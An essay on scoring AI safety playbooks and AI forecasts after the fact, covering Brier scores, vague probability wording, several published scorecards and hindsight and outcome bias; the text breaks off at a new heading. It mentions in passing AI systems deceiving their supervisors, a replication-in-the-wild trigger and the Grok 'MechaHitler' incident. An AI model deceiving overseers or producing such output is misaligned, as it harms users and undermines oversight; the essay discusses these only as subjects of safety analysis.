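# How to judge conditional and qualitative AI safety playbooks after the fact

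## What is an AI safety playbook, and why can it not be marked like a forecast?

An AI safety playbook is a document that recommends actions for reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. It is written for AI companies, governments or researchers, and usually lets them choose among several options. *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (Karnofsky, 2023) addresses a question Holden Karnofsky sometimes heard about the plan for avoiding a catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI systems with aims their makers did not intend. Karnofsky, who had earlier co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, disclosed that his wife was president of the AI company Anthropic. He now works there too, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

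In a reply published that June, he said he had a playbook but no plan. He thought people need a plan when doing nothing means almost certain failure and success depends on reaching several goals that nobody reaches by default, as when starting a company. He saw AI risk as different because humanity had a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field working on the problem stopped growing and had no surprising insights. People instead needed a set of plays, each of which might improve the odds, and a readiness to do more of whatever was working.

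Whether a document is a plan or a playbook affects how it can be graded later. A plan with five necessary steps fails if any one of them fails. Karnofsky's playbook can't fail this way, because he chose interventions that each help a little if they partly succeed and a lot if they largely succeed, even if people neglect the others. He described a small success and a large one for each of his four categories.

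| Category | Small success | Large success |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research (getting AI systems to do what people intend) | Training gives AI systems fewer chances to do well by deceiving their supervisors; or researchers produce one convincing demonstration of deception | A cheap technique that still works on systems far beyond human ability |
| Standards and monitoring | Several leading companies adopt a voluntary, imperfect standard for dangerous capabilities, and others feel pressure to follow | Governments copy the standard into law and enforce it abroad |
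| A successful, careful AI company | It earns money for safety work and develops practices that rivals can copy | It gains a lead of several months and spends it on automated safety research |
| Information security | A few very good specialists make it hard for a state to steal a powerful AI system | Barely applies, except for a "somewhat far-fetched" environment secure enough to hold misaligned AI |

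None of these entries has a date or a probability. A grader today could say roughly which of the events happened, but Karnofsky claimed that each event would improve the odds of avoiding catastrophe, and nobody can look up those odds.

Much of Karnofsky's advice from 2022 and 2023 came from a method he called nearcasting. The nearcaster asks what people should do if transformative AI (AI that could speed up science and technology enormously) arrives in a world much like the present one, typically soon and through the methods that companies already use. His main scenario is about an imaginary company, Magma, whose leaders have good reason to think they can build such a system within about a year and can hold it back for 6 to 24 months without a rival overtaking them. He also wrote three stories in which things go well and one in which they go badly. In *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take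 over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he says that he did not believe the stories. He used them to find recurring themes, and information security stood out because hardly any of the good outcomes would hold if someone stole a powerful model. So a nearcast isn't wrong merely because no company ended up in Magma's position.

### Five kinds of statement

Documents of this sort mix statements that need quite different tests.

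A *forecast* gives a probability for an event. In February 2023, Karnofsky's *What AI companies can do today to help* estimated an "at least 10%" chance of transformative AI within ten years. A forecaster does well if, over many forecasts, events given a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time, and if the probabilities are as far from 50% as the evidence allows.

A *load-bearing assumption* is a belief about the world that, if false, would require the advice to change. Karnofsky told Wiblin and Harris that much of the case for preparing in advance rests on the theory that AI progress could be explosively fast. If people could adapt to events as they came, he would be tempted to work on something else. Such an assumption succeeds if it is close enough to true that the advice based on it still holds.

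A *conditional recommendation* has the form "if the trigger occurs, take this action". In the *Playbook*, Karnofsky sketches one as part of a possible industry standard. If an AI system seems capable of everything it would need to replicate on its own "in the wild", its developer may not deploy it or significantly scale up without strong assurances of security and alignment. Outside experts would test the security by trying to break in, and the company would have to explain publicly why it believed the system was aligned. The responsible scaling policies companies began to publish later in 2023 take the same form. For such a recommendation to succeed, somebody has to notice the trigger and take the action, which then has to leave the world better off than the alternatives would have.

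An *unconditional recommendation* applies whatever happens. For example, Karnofsky advised AI companies to prioritise strong security "beyond what normal commercial incentives would call for". This advice is good if following it leads to a better outcome than ignoring it, even after accounting for its drawbacks, but a grader can observe only one of those outcomes.

A *commitment* is a promise by an organisation about its own conduct. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI much smarter than people, and pledged "20% of the compute [processing power] we've secured to date" over four years. A commitment succeeds, in the narrow sense, if the organisation keeps it, whether or not keeping it did any good.

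One page can contain most of these. In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that superintelligence "could arrive this decade", which sounds like a forecast but gives no probability. The company also assumed that people will not be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than they are. Its goal was to solve the core technical problem within four years. In a footnote, it set part of the test in advance, which is rare in this literature, by requiring a solution to include evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. The four years end in July 2027, but OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

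### How forecasters keep score

For forecasts, at least, the marking problem has had a good solution since 1950. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that forecasters would study the scoring system harder than the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, set out to remove the incentive for "hedging" or "playing the system". In the form that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give for events that either happen or do not, the Brier score is

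(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

Brier added up the squared gaps for both rain and no rain, so his scores are double the modern ones and run from 0 to 2. In his worked example, ten forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The difference between the two scores measures how well the forecasts distinguished wet days from dry ones.

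The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that forecasters expect their best score when they state what they really believe. Suppose someone believes that an event has an 80% chance. Saying so gives an expected penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while claiming either certainty or a cautious 60% raises it to 0.20. Honesty gives the lowest expected penalty because the gap between forecast and outcome is squared. As the stated probability rises towards certainty, each further step reduces the penalty by less if the event happens and increases it by more if it does not. Weighted by the forecaster's own belief, these two effects balance exactly when the stated probability equals that belief. If the penalty were the unsquared gap, the same forecaster would expect 0.32 for saying 80% and only 0.20 for claiming certainty, and so would have a reason to exaggerate.

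If a forecaster believes an event has probability q but reports p, the expected Brier penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is the penalty for misstating the belief. The second comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, which the forecaster cannot change. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) derives the same two quantities and describes a proper rule as one that "encourages You to be honest".

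*On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) describes a broad consensus across disciplines that scores for probabilities should be proper. Waghmare and Ziegel report that, among public forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, both of which are proper.

### What gets in the way

Karnofsky's ten-year forecast can almost be scored this way. If we read "at least 10%" as exactly 10% and agree on what counts as transformative AI, the forecast will score either 0.81 or 0.01 in February 2033. Most of the rest of a playbook cannot be scored this way, for four reasons.

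**Vague wording.** Karnofsky writes that it is plausible that AI systems will quickly become very powerful relative to their supervisors, but that he hasn't "seen a reason to put it at >50%". That wording fits any probability from 0 to 0.5. If it does happen, his Brier score could be anywhere from 0.25, the score for a 50% forecast, to 1, the worst possible score.

Commitments are also hard to mark, even when they contain a figure. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that about half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work said it never received anything close to the promised share. One of them added that nobody had settled how to count it. It might have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% a year at first with the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, the promise was not yet broken when the team was disbanded. OpenAI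 had also pledged the compute to the problem and described the team only as its "chief basic research bet", so a defender could count spending elsewhere in the company. The sources' account is still damning, but calling the promise broken requires some interpretation.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had the same problem on a larger scale in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They wanted to grade 16 companies on eight promises that the White House had secured from 2023 onwards, but found that the text gave no clear way to decide whether a company had kept them. They had to write 30 yes-or-no indicators before they could score anyone. The companies averaged 53%, though the figure might well have been different under another team's criteria.

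Some rules in a playbook are never tested because the event that would trigger them never occurs. If no AI system ever seems able to replicate on its own, for example, we can't tell from the results whether the rule for that case was wise or foolish. Much the same is true when the trigger occurs but the company doesn't follow the rule.

Scoring only what people can observe can even reward a false forecast. The 2025 paper *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* gives an example in which a forecaster states the chance of an event under each of two courses, and the forecast affects which course comes about. An honest forecast leads to a course where the true chance is 50% and the expected Brier penalty is 0.25. By falsely stating a 20% chance for that course, the forecaster can steer events to the other one, where the true chance is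 25% and the expected penalty is only about 0.19. Nobody catches the lie, because nobody sees what would have happened on the first course.

A playbook is meant to change what happens, whereas a weather forecast has no effect on the rain. Karnofsky suggested that once several top AI companies had adopted a safety standard, it would look odd for others to hold out, and by publishing the idea he may have made it slightly more likely to come true. A warning can instead make itself look wrong, because if companies heed it and avert the disaster, it looks like a false alarm. Here too, the record of what companies did is a poor guide. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did about each commitment, partly because the public evidence leaves it unclear whether they changed their behaviour at all.

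Waghmare and Ziegel describe the standard way to compare two forecasters, which is to average their scores over many occasions. The central claims of a safety playbook can be scored only once, because the transition to advanced AI will not be repeated many times. Suppose that the true chance of some AI disaster is 40%, and that one adviser says 40% and another says 10%. If the disaster does not happen, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, so the worse-informed adviser gets the better score. There is a 60% chance of this result. Over a hundred similar cases, the better-informed adviser would almost certainly have the better average.

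### Good decisions and good results

The last example shows the difference between decision quality and outcome, which people often confuse. *Decision quality* is how good a choice was given what could be known at the time, and the outcome is what followed. Dawid and Musio formalize the distinction. A person with beliefs P about the world picks an action a, the world then turns out to be in state x, and the person suffers a loss L(x, a). Before x is known, the best choice is the action with the lowest average loss under P. Afterwards, everyone sees only the single loss L(x, a).

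Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 20 units that has a 10% chance of occurring. Buying it is right, because going without it costs 2 units on average. But nine times out of ten, the person who goes without it ends up 1 unit better off.

Dawid and Musio also show that virtually any decision problem yields a proper scoring rule, which scores a person's stated beliefs by the loss from the action those beliefs recommend. In principle, practical advice can therefore be scored as rigorously as rain forecasts, but only if the grader has an agreed measure of loss and knows what the recommended action would have led to, even if nobody took it. AI safety has no settled measure of loss, and when nobody follows a piece of advice, there are no results to inspect.

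In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky described "success without dignity", a future in which people do everything wrong, alignment research produces no breakthrough, and things turn out fine anyway through good luck. Early human-level systems happen to be safe enough, and people then use them to work on the harder problems. Someone grading the advice of 2023 in that future would see that the companies that ignored it had come to no harm, and might conclude that it had been unnecessary. To judge the advice itself, the grader would have to ask how likely that outcome looked from the evidence available in 2023, which is hard to do fairly for someone who already knows what happened.

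## How can a vague statement be given a verdict?

To judge whether advice was reasonable, we first have to know what its author was claiming. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* describes this problem in intelligence work. In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate concluded that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, whose staff had read it as much less likely. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, even though they had all agreed to the same sentence.

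Kent and a colleague drew up a table to stop this happening again.

| Phrase | Chance that the event happens |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

He deliberately left "possible" without a number. He used it for events that are neither certain nor impossible when the writer cannot say more, so he thought nobody should put "serious" or "distinct" in front of it. He treated "could", "may" and "might" as synonyms, and playbooks are full of these words. Some people wanted the table inside the back cover of every estimate, but a good many laughed at it. A companion survey, the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, found that the most common reading of "serious possibility" was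 60% among analysts and 70% among policy staff. Only about half the people in each group came within ten points of their group's most common answer.

### A procedure for vague documents

In *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012) developed a method for scoring vague documents and tried it on 14 political forecasts from two commercial publishers and the US intelligence community. A grader of AI documents can take most of the following steps from their method.

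1. Extract the claims, using a rule that somebody else could repeat. Otherwise it is easy to pick the claims that came true. Lehner's team took every unconditional forecast, however vague, and ended up with 237.
2. Fix the wording and the date. Copy each claim from the version its author published at the time, and set a deadline if the author gave none.
3. Write the criteria before looking at the evidence. They should say what would make the claim true, false or partly true, and what kind of source will settle it.
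4. Use several graders who work separately. Lehner's team asked one group to read each document and write down the probability it conveyed, whatever they believed themselves. Other people, who had not seen the documents, researched whether the events had happened.
5. Report how often the graders agreed.
6. Give a verdict under the weakest fair reading and another under the strongest. If they match, the vagueness did no harm. If they differ, the grader should publish both.

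Lehner and colleagues left vague events as they were worded and let their raters answer "I don't know". Advance criteria and double verdicts go beyond that method.

One of their documents, a 2007 estimate on Iraq, described Turkey as determined to eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers put the implied chance that Turkey would do so by mid-2009 at 70%, 30% and 50%. One rater then judged that Turkey had done so and another that it had not, so the claim got no score. The same estimate implied that Syria would keep sheltering exiled Iraqi Baathists. The readers put the implied chance of that at 70% to 95%, and both raters agreed that Syria had kept sheltering them.

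Whenever two raters both committed themselves to true or false, they agreed 79% of the time. This gives a rough idea of how reliable one rater is. If each is right with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.79

The solution is a ≈ 0.88, so a single rater would get about one verdict in eight wrong. If raters read the same news and make the same mistakes, the true error rate is higher. Most of the AI scorecards below were graded by one person or one small team.

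### Testing the numbers behind the words

A larger study suggests that professional forecasts can do well under this kind of scoring. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examined nearly seven years of work by 15 analysts in a Canadian government unit. In internal drafts, the analysts had put numbers beside their forecasts, such as 1/10 next to "very unlikely", so nobody had to guess what they meant. They left these numbers out of the finished reports. The unit considered "could" and "might" too imprecise for a number.

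The researchers scored 1,514 forecasts and found an average Brier score of 0.074. They split it into three parts:

Brier score = variance − discrimination + calibration error
0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The variance is the score an analyst would get by quoting the overall frequency of events every time. Discrimination is the improvement from telling likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration error is the penalty when, for example, events rated at 75% don't happen 75% of the time. These analysts were mostly too cautious, and the best-fitting correction changed a forecast of 75% to 90%.

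About a fifth of the numerical forecasts had no clear outcome, and leaving them out could have made the forecasts look more accurate than they were. When Mandel and Barnes put them back with partial scores, the average score rose only to 0.090. In a separate check, they counted every "could" and "might" as 50%, which gave an average of 0.097. Two outside experts coded the outcomes and agreed on 90% of the 50 cases they both checked.

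Converting words to numbers after the fact has also worked, at least in intelligence reports. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017) did this for 2,013 forecasts and again found very good calibration, with some underconfidence. But in the 2014 study, analysts chose from nine permitted values and a manager reviewed each forecast. Neither constraint applies to a blogger who writes "plausible". Both the 2014 study and Lehner and colleagues also left out conditional forecasts, which make up much of the advice in playbooks.

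### How people have graded AI documents

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI progress from 2025 until AI becomes superintelligent in late 2027. AI Futures graded the first year of its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each of 15 numerical predictions, it estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half speed. Its overall figure was about 0.65.

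The individual results varied a lot. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding ability, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion.

A grader first needs to choose which version of a prediction to judge, because the result can depend on the version. METR, a group that tests AI systems, tracks how long a coding task, measured in human working time, AI can finish with 80% reliability. AI Futures reported that progress on this measure was 1.04 times the pace predicted by the central path of its April 2025 model, but 0.66 times the pace predicted by the graph it had originally shared, which contained an error.

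The team assessed the scenario's prose more loosely, adding comments such as "seems correct" and "broadly accurate" to each passage without setting criteria first. In *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside grader reached the same verdict as the team on a passage about AI assistants that can make purchases but struggle to find many users. That agreement is mildly reassuring, though "struggle" could describe many levels of adoption.

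The scenario also said that by late 2025 deployed AI systems would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. This incident counts against the claim on a plain reading, but a footnote limited the claim to behaviour that users did not encourage, and users had prompted some of Grok's behaviour. AI Futures called the case unclear, which is probably right.

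The rest of a document can also change how a claim should be read. One reader took a line about companies frequently updating their models to mean continual learning, with models retrained every day or week, and gave it a B or B-minus. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, replied on the AI Futures blog that the scenario puts continual learning in early 2027, so nobody should grade it as a prediction for 2025. His objection was reasonable, and a grader who extracts sentences one at a time will miss such context.

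Some passages were already true when the scenario came out. The team admitted that its description of how companies train models was "an easy one". *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, which grades an earlier scenario, gives each claim a mark from 0 to 2 for correctness and another from 1 to 5 for difficulty. This limits the credit an author can earn for obvious claims, although the grader judges difficulty after seeing what happened.

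Claims about alignment are even harder to grade. A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* complained that nobody can grade "the model was aligned" until something goes badly wrong. A well-behaved model could be aligned, or it could have a flaw that nobody has found.

The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), by a consultant with no connection to the scenario's writers, covers 53 of the scenario's claims. Each claim has a page with its original wording, the evidence on both sides and what would change its status. AI agents gather evidence every week, and the consultant approves each status change himself. His results broadly match those of AI Futures, but he uses that team's grading as one of his reference points, so the match is weaker support than it looks.

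One grader of *Situational Awareness* also stated in advance what would change a verdict, which is the best feature of his scorecard. In that 2024 essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI might match human researchers by 2027. Two years later, the grader marked three of eight predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong one was that open models, which anyone can download, would fade while American companies kept a lasting advantage. In mid-2026 open models were only three to six months behind. The grader judged the prediction as a careful reader in 2024 would have understood it, because the essay's advice on guarding secrets depends on that broader claim. A defender could say that Aschenbrenner meant only that the very best models would stay private, which was true. The grader would reopen the verdict if the gap grew beyond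 about 18 months for two generations of models in a row.

### The same record, different totals

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has an unusually long record of graded predictions. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition marks them as hits, partials or misses. The writers grade themselves, but they never edit the original wording and they publish a reason for every verdict. A partial is a prediction that got the direction right but missed a specific condition, such as one that named the right trend but the wrong company. By 2026 they had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses.

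That is a success rate of 48% if only hits count, 57% if partials earn half a point, and 67% if they earn a full point. The choice matters more for the latest ten predictions, from 2025. Two were hits, three were misses and five were partials, so the score could be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

| Record | Lowest result | Middle result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 annual predictions, 2018 to 2025 | 48%: hits only | 57%: half credit for partials | 67%: full credit for partials |
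| The ten from 2025 alone | 20%: hits only | 45%: half credit | 70%: full credit |
| 53 claims from *AI 2027* | 26%: confirmed only | 51%: also those ahead or on track | 87%: the same, without "emerging" and untestable claims |
| Pace of progress against *AI 2027* | 58–66%: averages over categories | 75%: mean of 15 predictions | 84%: median of 15 predictions |

The *AI 2027 Tracker* lists 14 claims as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable. The 87% comes from leaving out the last two groups and counting the confirmed, ahead and on-track claims as successes, which gives 27 out of 31. This doesn't change any individual verdict. Counting "ahead" claims as successes is also a choice, since a forecaster whose event arrives a year early got the date wrong.

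For the pace of progress, the difference comes from averaging over categories instead of individual predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly growing on schedule. AI Futures preferred to average over categories because it cared more about what AI could do with a given amount of computing power. That is a good reason, though it would be more convincing if the team had given it before seeing the results. A category's average can also hide differences within it. In a reply on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that the 80% score a critic had quoted for revenue was an average of revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, and company valuation, which was behind.

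The early reception of *AI 2027* shows how much the choice of claims alone can affect a verdict. Three and a half months after *AI 2027* was published, *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) disputed a tracker that credited the scenario with "100% accuracy".

Hit rates are also hard to interpret when the predictions have no probabilities attached. The State of AI Report defends its 48% hit rate by pointing out that most of its predictions were for unlikely events, such as a particular takeover collapsing. That rate would be excellent if the events had an average chance of 20%, but worse than expected if the average was 60%. The report never gave probabilities, so there is no way to tell how good its score is.

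### Ten forecasts with odds attached

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, made forecasts for five kinds of task. For each, she chose an easier feat that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and a harder one that she thought had about a 20% chance. She published a provisional grading, as of 13 August, in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | Easier feat (80%) | Harder feat (20%) |
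|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon or similar as well as a typical ten-year-old: done | Win at *Slay the Spire 2* as often as a top player: not yet |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party for about 20: unclear | Organize a wedding for 100: far from it |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute story from one paragraph: close, no good example | Make a ten-minute film of festival standard: not yet |
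| Designing games | Make a passable two-hour visual novel: probably done | Make a ten-hour text adventure or a visual novel as good as named favourites: not yet |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference: ambiguous |

Two AI models, Anthropic's Fable and another called Sol, did much of the checking. They gave different answers about the birthday party. Fable answered that an AI had probably organized one already without anyone documenting it, and Sol answered that this had probably not happened yet. Cotra leaned towards Sol but marked the forecast unclear, because an AI might manage the whole party if somebody spent more on the software and computing than a child's party is worth. The models had the same evidence but drew different conclusions from the lack of a public example, and Cotra's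 criteria didn't cover how to interpret that.

Fable also began by counting the four-minute video as done, because several startups seemed to advertise this. When Cotra asked for the best specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming, and the verdict went back to "very close". Anyone who uses AI graders should probably ask for such examples before accepting a yes. It also helps to record the graders' settings, as Cotra did. A payment problem had left Sol on a faster setting for part of the work. Fable was not a neutral judge of the Pokémon forecast, because one of the two completed games that Cotra cited was its own.

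Cotra had the most trouble judging her forecast about a mathematics paper. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples verified by formal proof-checking software, and she announced on X that AI had beaten her forecast. Several people replied that AI agents could not explain their results well enough to write the paper unaided. The January forecast was about whether AI could "write a paper" from scratch. Cotra replied that she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics, and called the forecast ambiguous but beaten "in spirit". Readers in January could not have known that, and the critics have the better case on the wording alone.

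The Pokémon verdict depended on a measure Cotra had not specified. Claude Opus 4.7 finished one game in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and Fable finished another in June in about 50 hours. She compared the AIs with a ten-year-old on playing time, where Fable came fairly close, and on computation, where she estimated that the AI needed far less than a child's brain. She may well be right, but she chose computation as the fairest test only after the games were over.

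The wording of the *Slay the Spire 2* forecast had also changed. The January text cross-posted in Planned Obsolescence requires results like those of "a top player", while the August version adds that the player has had 50 hours of practice. The change makes the feat easier, but it didn't affect the verdict because the AI agents were still well short of the easier standard.

Because Cotra attached odds to her predictions, we can calculate how much the ambiguity affects her score. Suppose the year had ended on 13 August. A strict grader would credit AI only with Pokémon and the Olympiad problem, which are two of the five easier feats, and with none of the harder ones. Cotra's average Brier score would be 0.22, not much better than the 0.25 she would get by saying 50% every time. A generous grader would add the visual novel, the party and the paper, for a total of four of the five easier feats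 and one of the five harder ones. Her score would then be 0.16, exactly what a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects from odds of 80% and 20%. Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

### Do graders invent precision?

One of the opponents Kent called "the poets" told him that he was using artificial definitions to give language a "bogus precision". This objection is more serious when a grader chooses the number, because an author can at least say what they meant by "likely". A grader who reads someone else's "likely" as 70% may be scoring a forecast the author never made.

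Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*, found evidence that this happens. In the data he reanalysed, five analysts first gave their own forecast on a question, then read an intelligence report and wrote down the forecast it conveyed. The two sets of forecasts had a correlation of 0.52, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The analysts who forecast well themselves also made the reports look accurate. Some correlation is natural, because reports and readers draw on the same facts, and asking for personal forecasts first probably increased it. Still, the accuracy the study measured for the reports depended partly on the analysts who read them.

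Numbers do add something to judgements of this kind, though some people conclude otherwise. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into broad bands like those that common phrases suggest. Rounding made the forecasts consistently less accurate, so the precision had contained information. This is a strong argument for authors to state numbers, but it doesn't help a grader recover a number that the author never gave.

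A grader can avoid most of the problem by scoring the whole range of fair readings. The Soviet bloc did not attack Yugoslavia in 1951, so "serious possibility" gets a very good Brier score of 0.04 if it meant 20%, as one board member had in mind, and a terrible 0.64 if it meant 80%, as another did. Averaging the members' probabilities would give a respectable-looking score of about 0.25 and hide that the sentence could not be scored. Where the range is narrow, as with the Syrian claim, using a single number does little harm.

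### One sentence from Karnofsky's playbook

In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Karnofsky considers an AI company that gets a "several-month 'lead' on everyone else". He writes that such a lead "could enable huge amounts of automated alignment research", and that the company could use its first roughly human-level systems for other useful work, such as assessing threats.

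The sentence contains a trigger (the lead) and a claim about what would follow. It contains no forecast that any company will get such a lead, so a grader should not add one. The wording dates from June 2023 and has no deadline. The criteria for grading it at the end of 2026 might look like this.

| Words | Weakest fair reading | Strongest fair reading |
|---|---|---|
| "several-month 'lead' on everyone else" | No rival releases an equally capable system for three months | No rival has one for three months, even unreleased |
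| "could enable" | The company would be able to do the research | The company would probably do it |
| "huge amounts" | More than its human staff could do in that time | Enough to change how safe the next systems are |

Putting a number on "could" would not help, because the most common reading in the CIA survey was 50%, and a 50% forecast scores the same whether or not the event happens.

The evidence fairly clearly suggests that the trigger had not been met, at least up to early 2026. AI Futures had imagined a leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in its grading it put the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. One reader doubted that any company was in the lead, since different ones were ahead in different areas. Open models trailed by three to six months in mid-2026, but that gap doesn't qualify because it was between a group of leading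 companies and open models, and Karnofsky wrote "everyone else".

The trigger had not occurred by early 2026 on the weaker reading, and it is unlikely to have occurred on the stronger one, though outsiders can't see unreleased systems. The verdict is "untested" either way. That would change if one company kept a clear lead for three months in AI that can do research. Graders would then need to know how much alignment research its systems did in that time, which they could learn only if the company published it or let someone inspect its work.

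## How does knowing the outcome distort the verdict?

Clear criteria can settle what happened, but the grader still has to judge whether the advice was reasonable when it was given, while already knowing how things turned out. That knowledge can distort the verdict through *hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable than it was, and *outcome bias*, the tendency to rate a decision by its result instead of the reasons available at the time.

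Suppose an AI company releases a model after putting the chance of serious misuse at 5%, and serious misuse follows. A grader with hindsight bias concludes that the chance must have looked more like 30%. A grader with outcome bias accepts the 5% but still thinks worse of the release than if nothing had gone wrong. Documents from before the release can help with hindsight bias by showing what people knew, but they do less about outcome bias, which can persist when everybody agrees on the odds. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021) reports that people's scores on tests of different biases correlate only weakly, so a grader who resists one of these errors may well make the other.

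### What the experiments found

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes the classic experiments on hindsight bias. Students in Israel read 150-word accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Each account had four possible endings. One group read only the account. Four other groups each read it with an extra sentence that presented a different ending as the true one, so three of the four got a false ending. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

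Students who had read no ending put the chance of a British victory at 34% on average, compared with 57% among those who had read that the British won. False endings also raised estimates. Students who believed the Gurkhas had won put the chance of that outcome at 38% on average, compared with 21% among those who had read no ending. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read an ending rated it likelier than those who had read none, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

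The endings also changed which facts seemed important. Students read that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Those who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this fact at 5.8 out of 7, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.1. A grader who looks for warning signs that an author missed may likewise give more weight to facts that fit the known outcome.

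Fischhoff then gave 80 students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without it. The gap shrank only slightly, to 9.2 points. When he asked another 94 to guess how students who didn't know the ending had answered, the gap was 8.7 points. Neither reduction was statistically significant.

Replications have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome, with 890 participants. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, gives their average effect as 0.60 standard deviations, which is fairly large. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, filed their plan in advance, ran a replication with 431 Brazilians, and found no significant difference. When they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was only 0.12. The database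 also lists a second failed replication, from 2024, but the two may share data, since both also looked at depressive symptoms. Researchers have found hindsight bias in many other settings, so it is probably real, but we can't assume that it always adds ten points.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, isolated outcome bias by stating the odds and keeping them fixed while the outcome varied. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Twenty students rated his physician's decision to operate on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Over seven such pairs of cases, the successful version scored 0.70 higher on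 average. The researchers later asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but those seven had also shown the bias.

Because the students might have suspected that the physician knew more than they did, a later experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. A man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Their ratings also depended on the result of the option he turned down. When he took the $200, they rated that choice 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have failed and 9.3 if it would have paid off.

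*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case in a preregistered study of 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did. This is strong evidence, though it comes from a single scenario.

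Unlike the students in the 1988 study, most of these people thought that the outcome *should* count. Only 44 said it should not, and they still rated the successful decision higher, by 0.64 standard deviations. A team therefore needs to agree, before it grades a playbook, to grade the decision and not the result, though agreeing will not remove the bias.

### When an outcome is fair evidence

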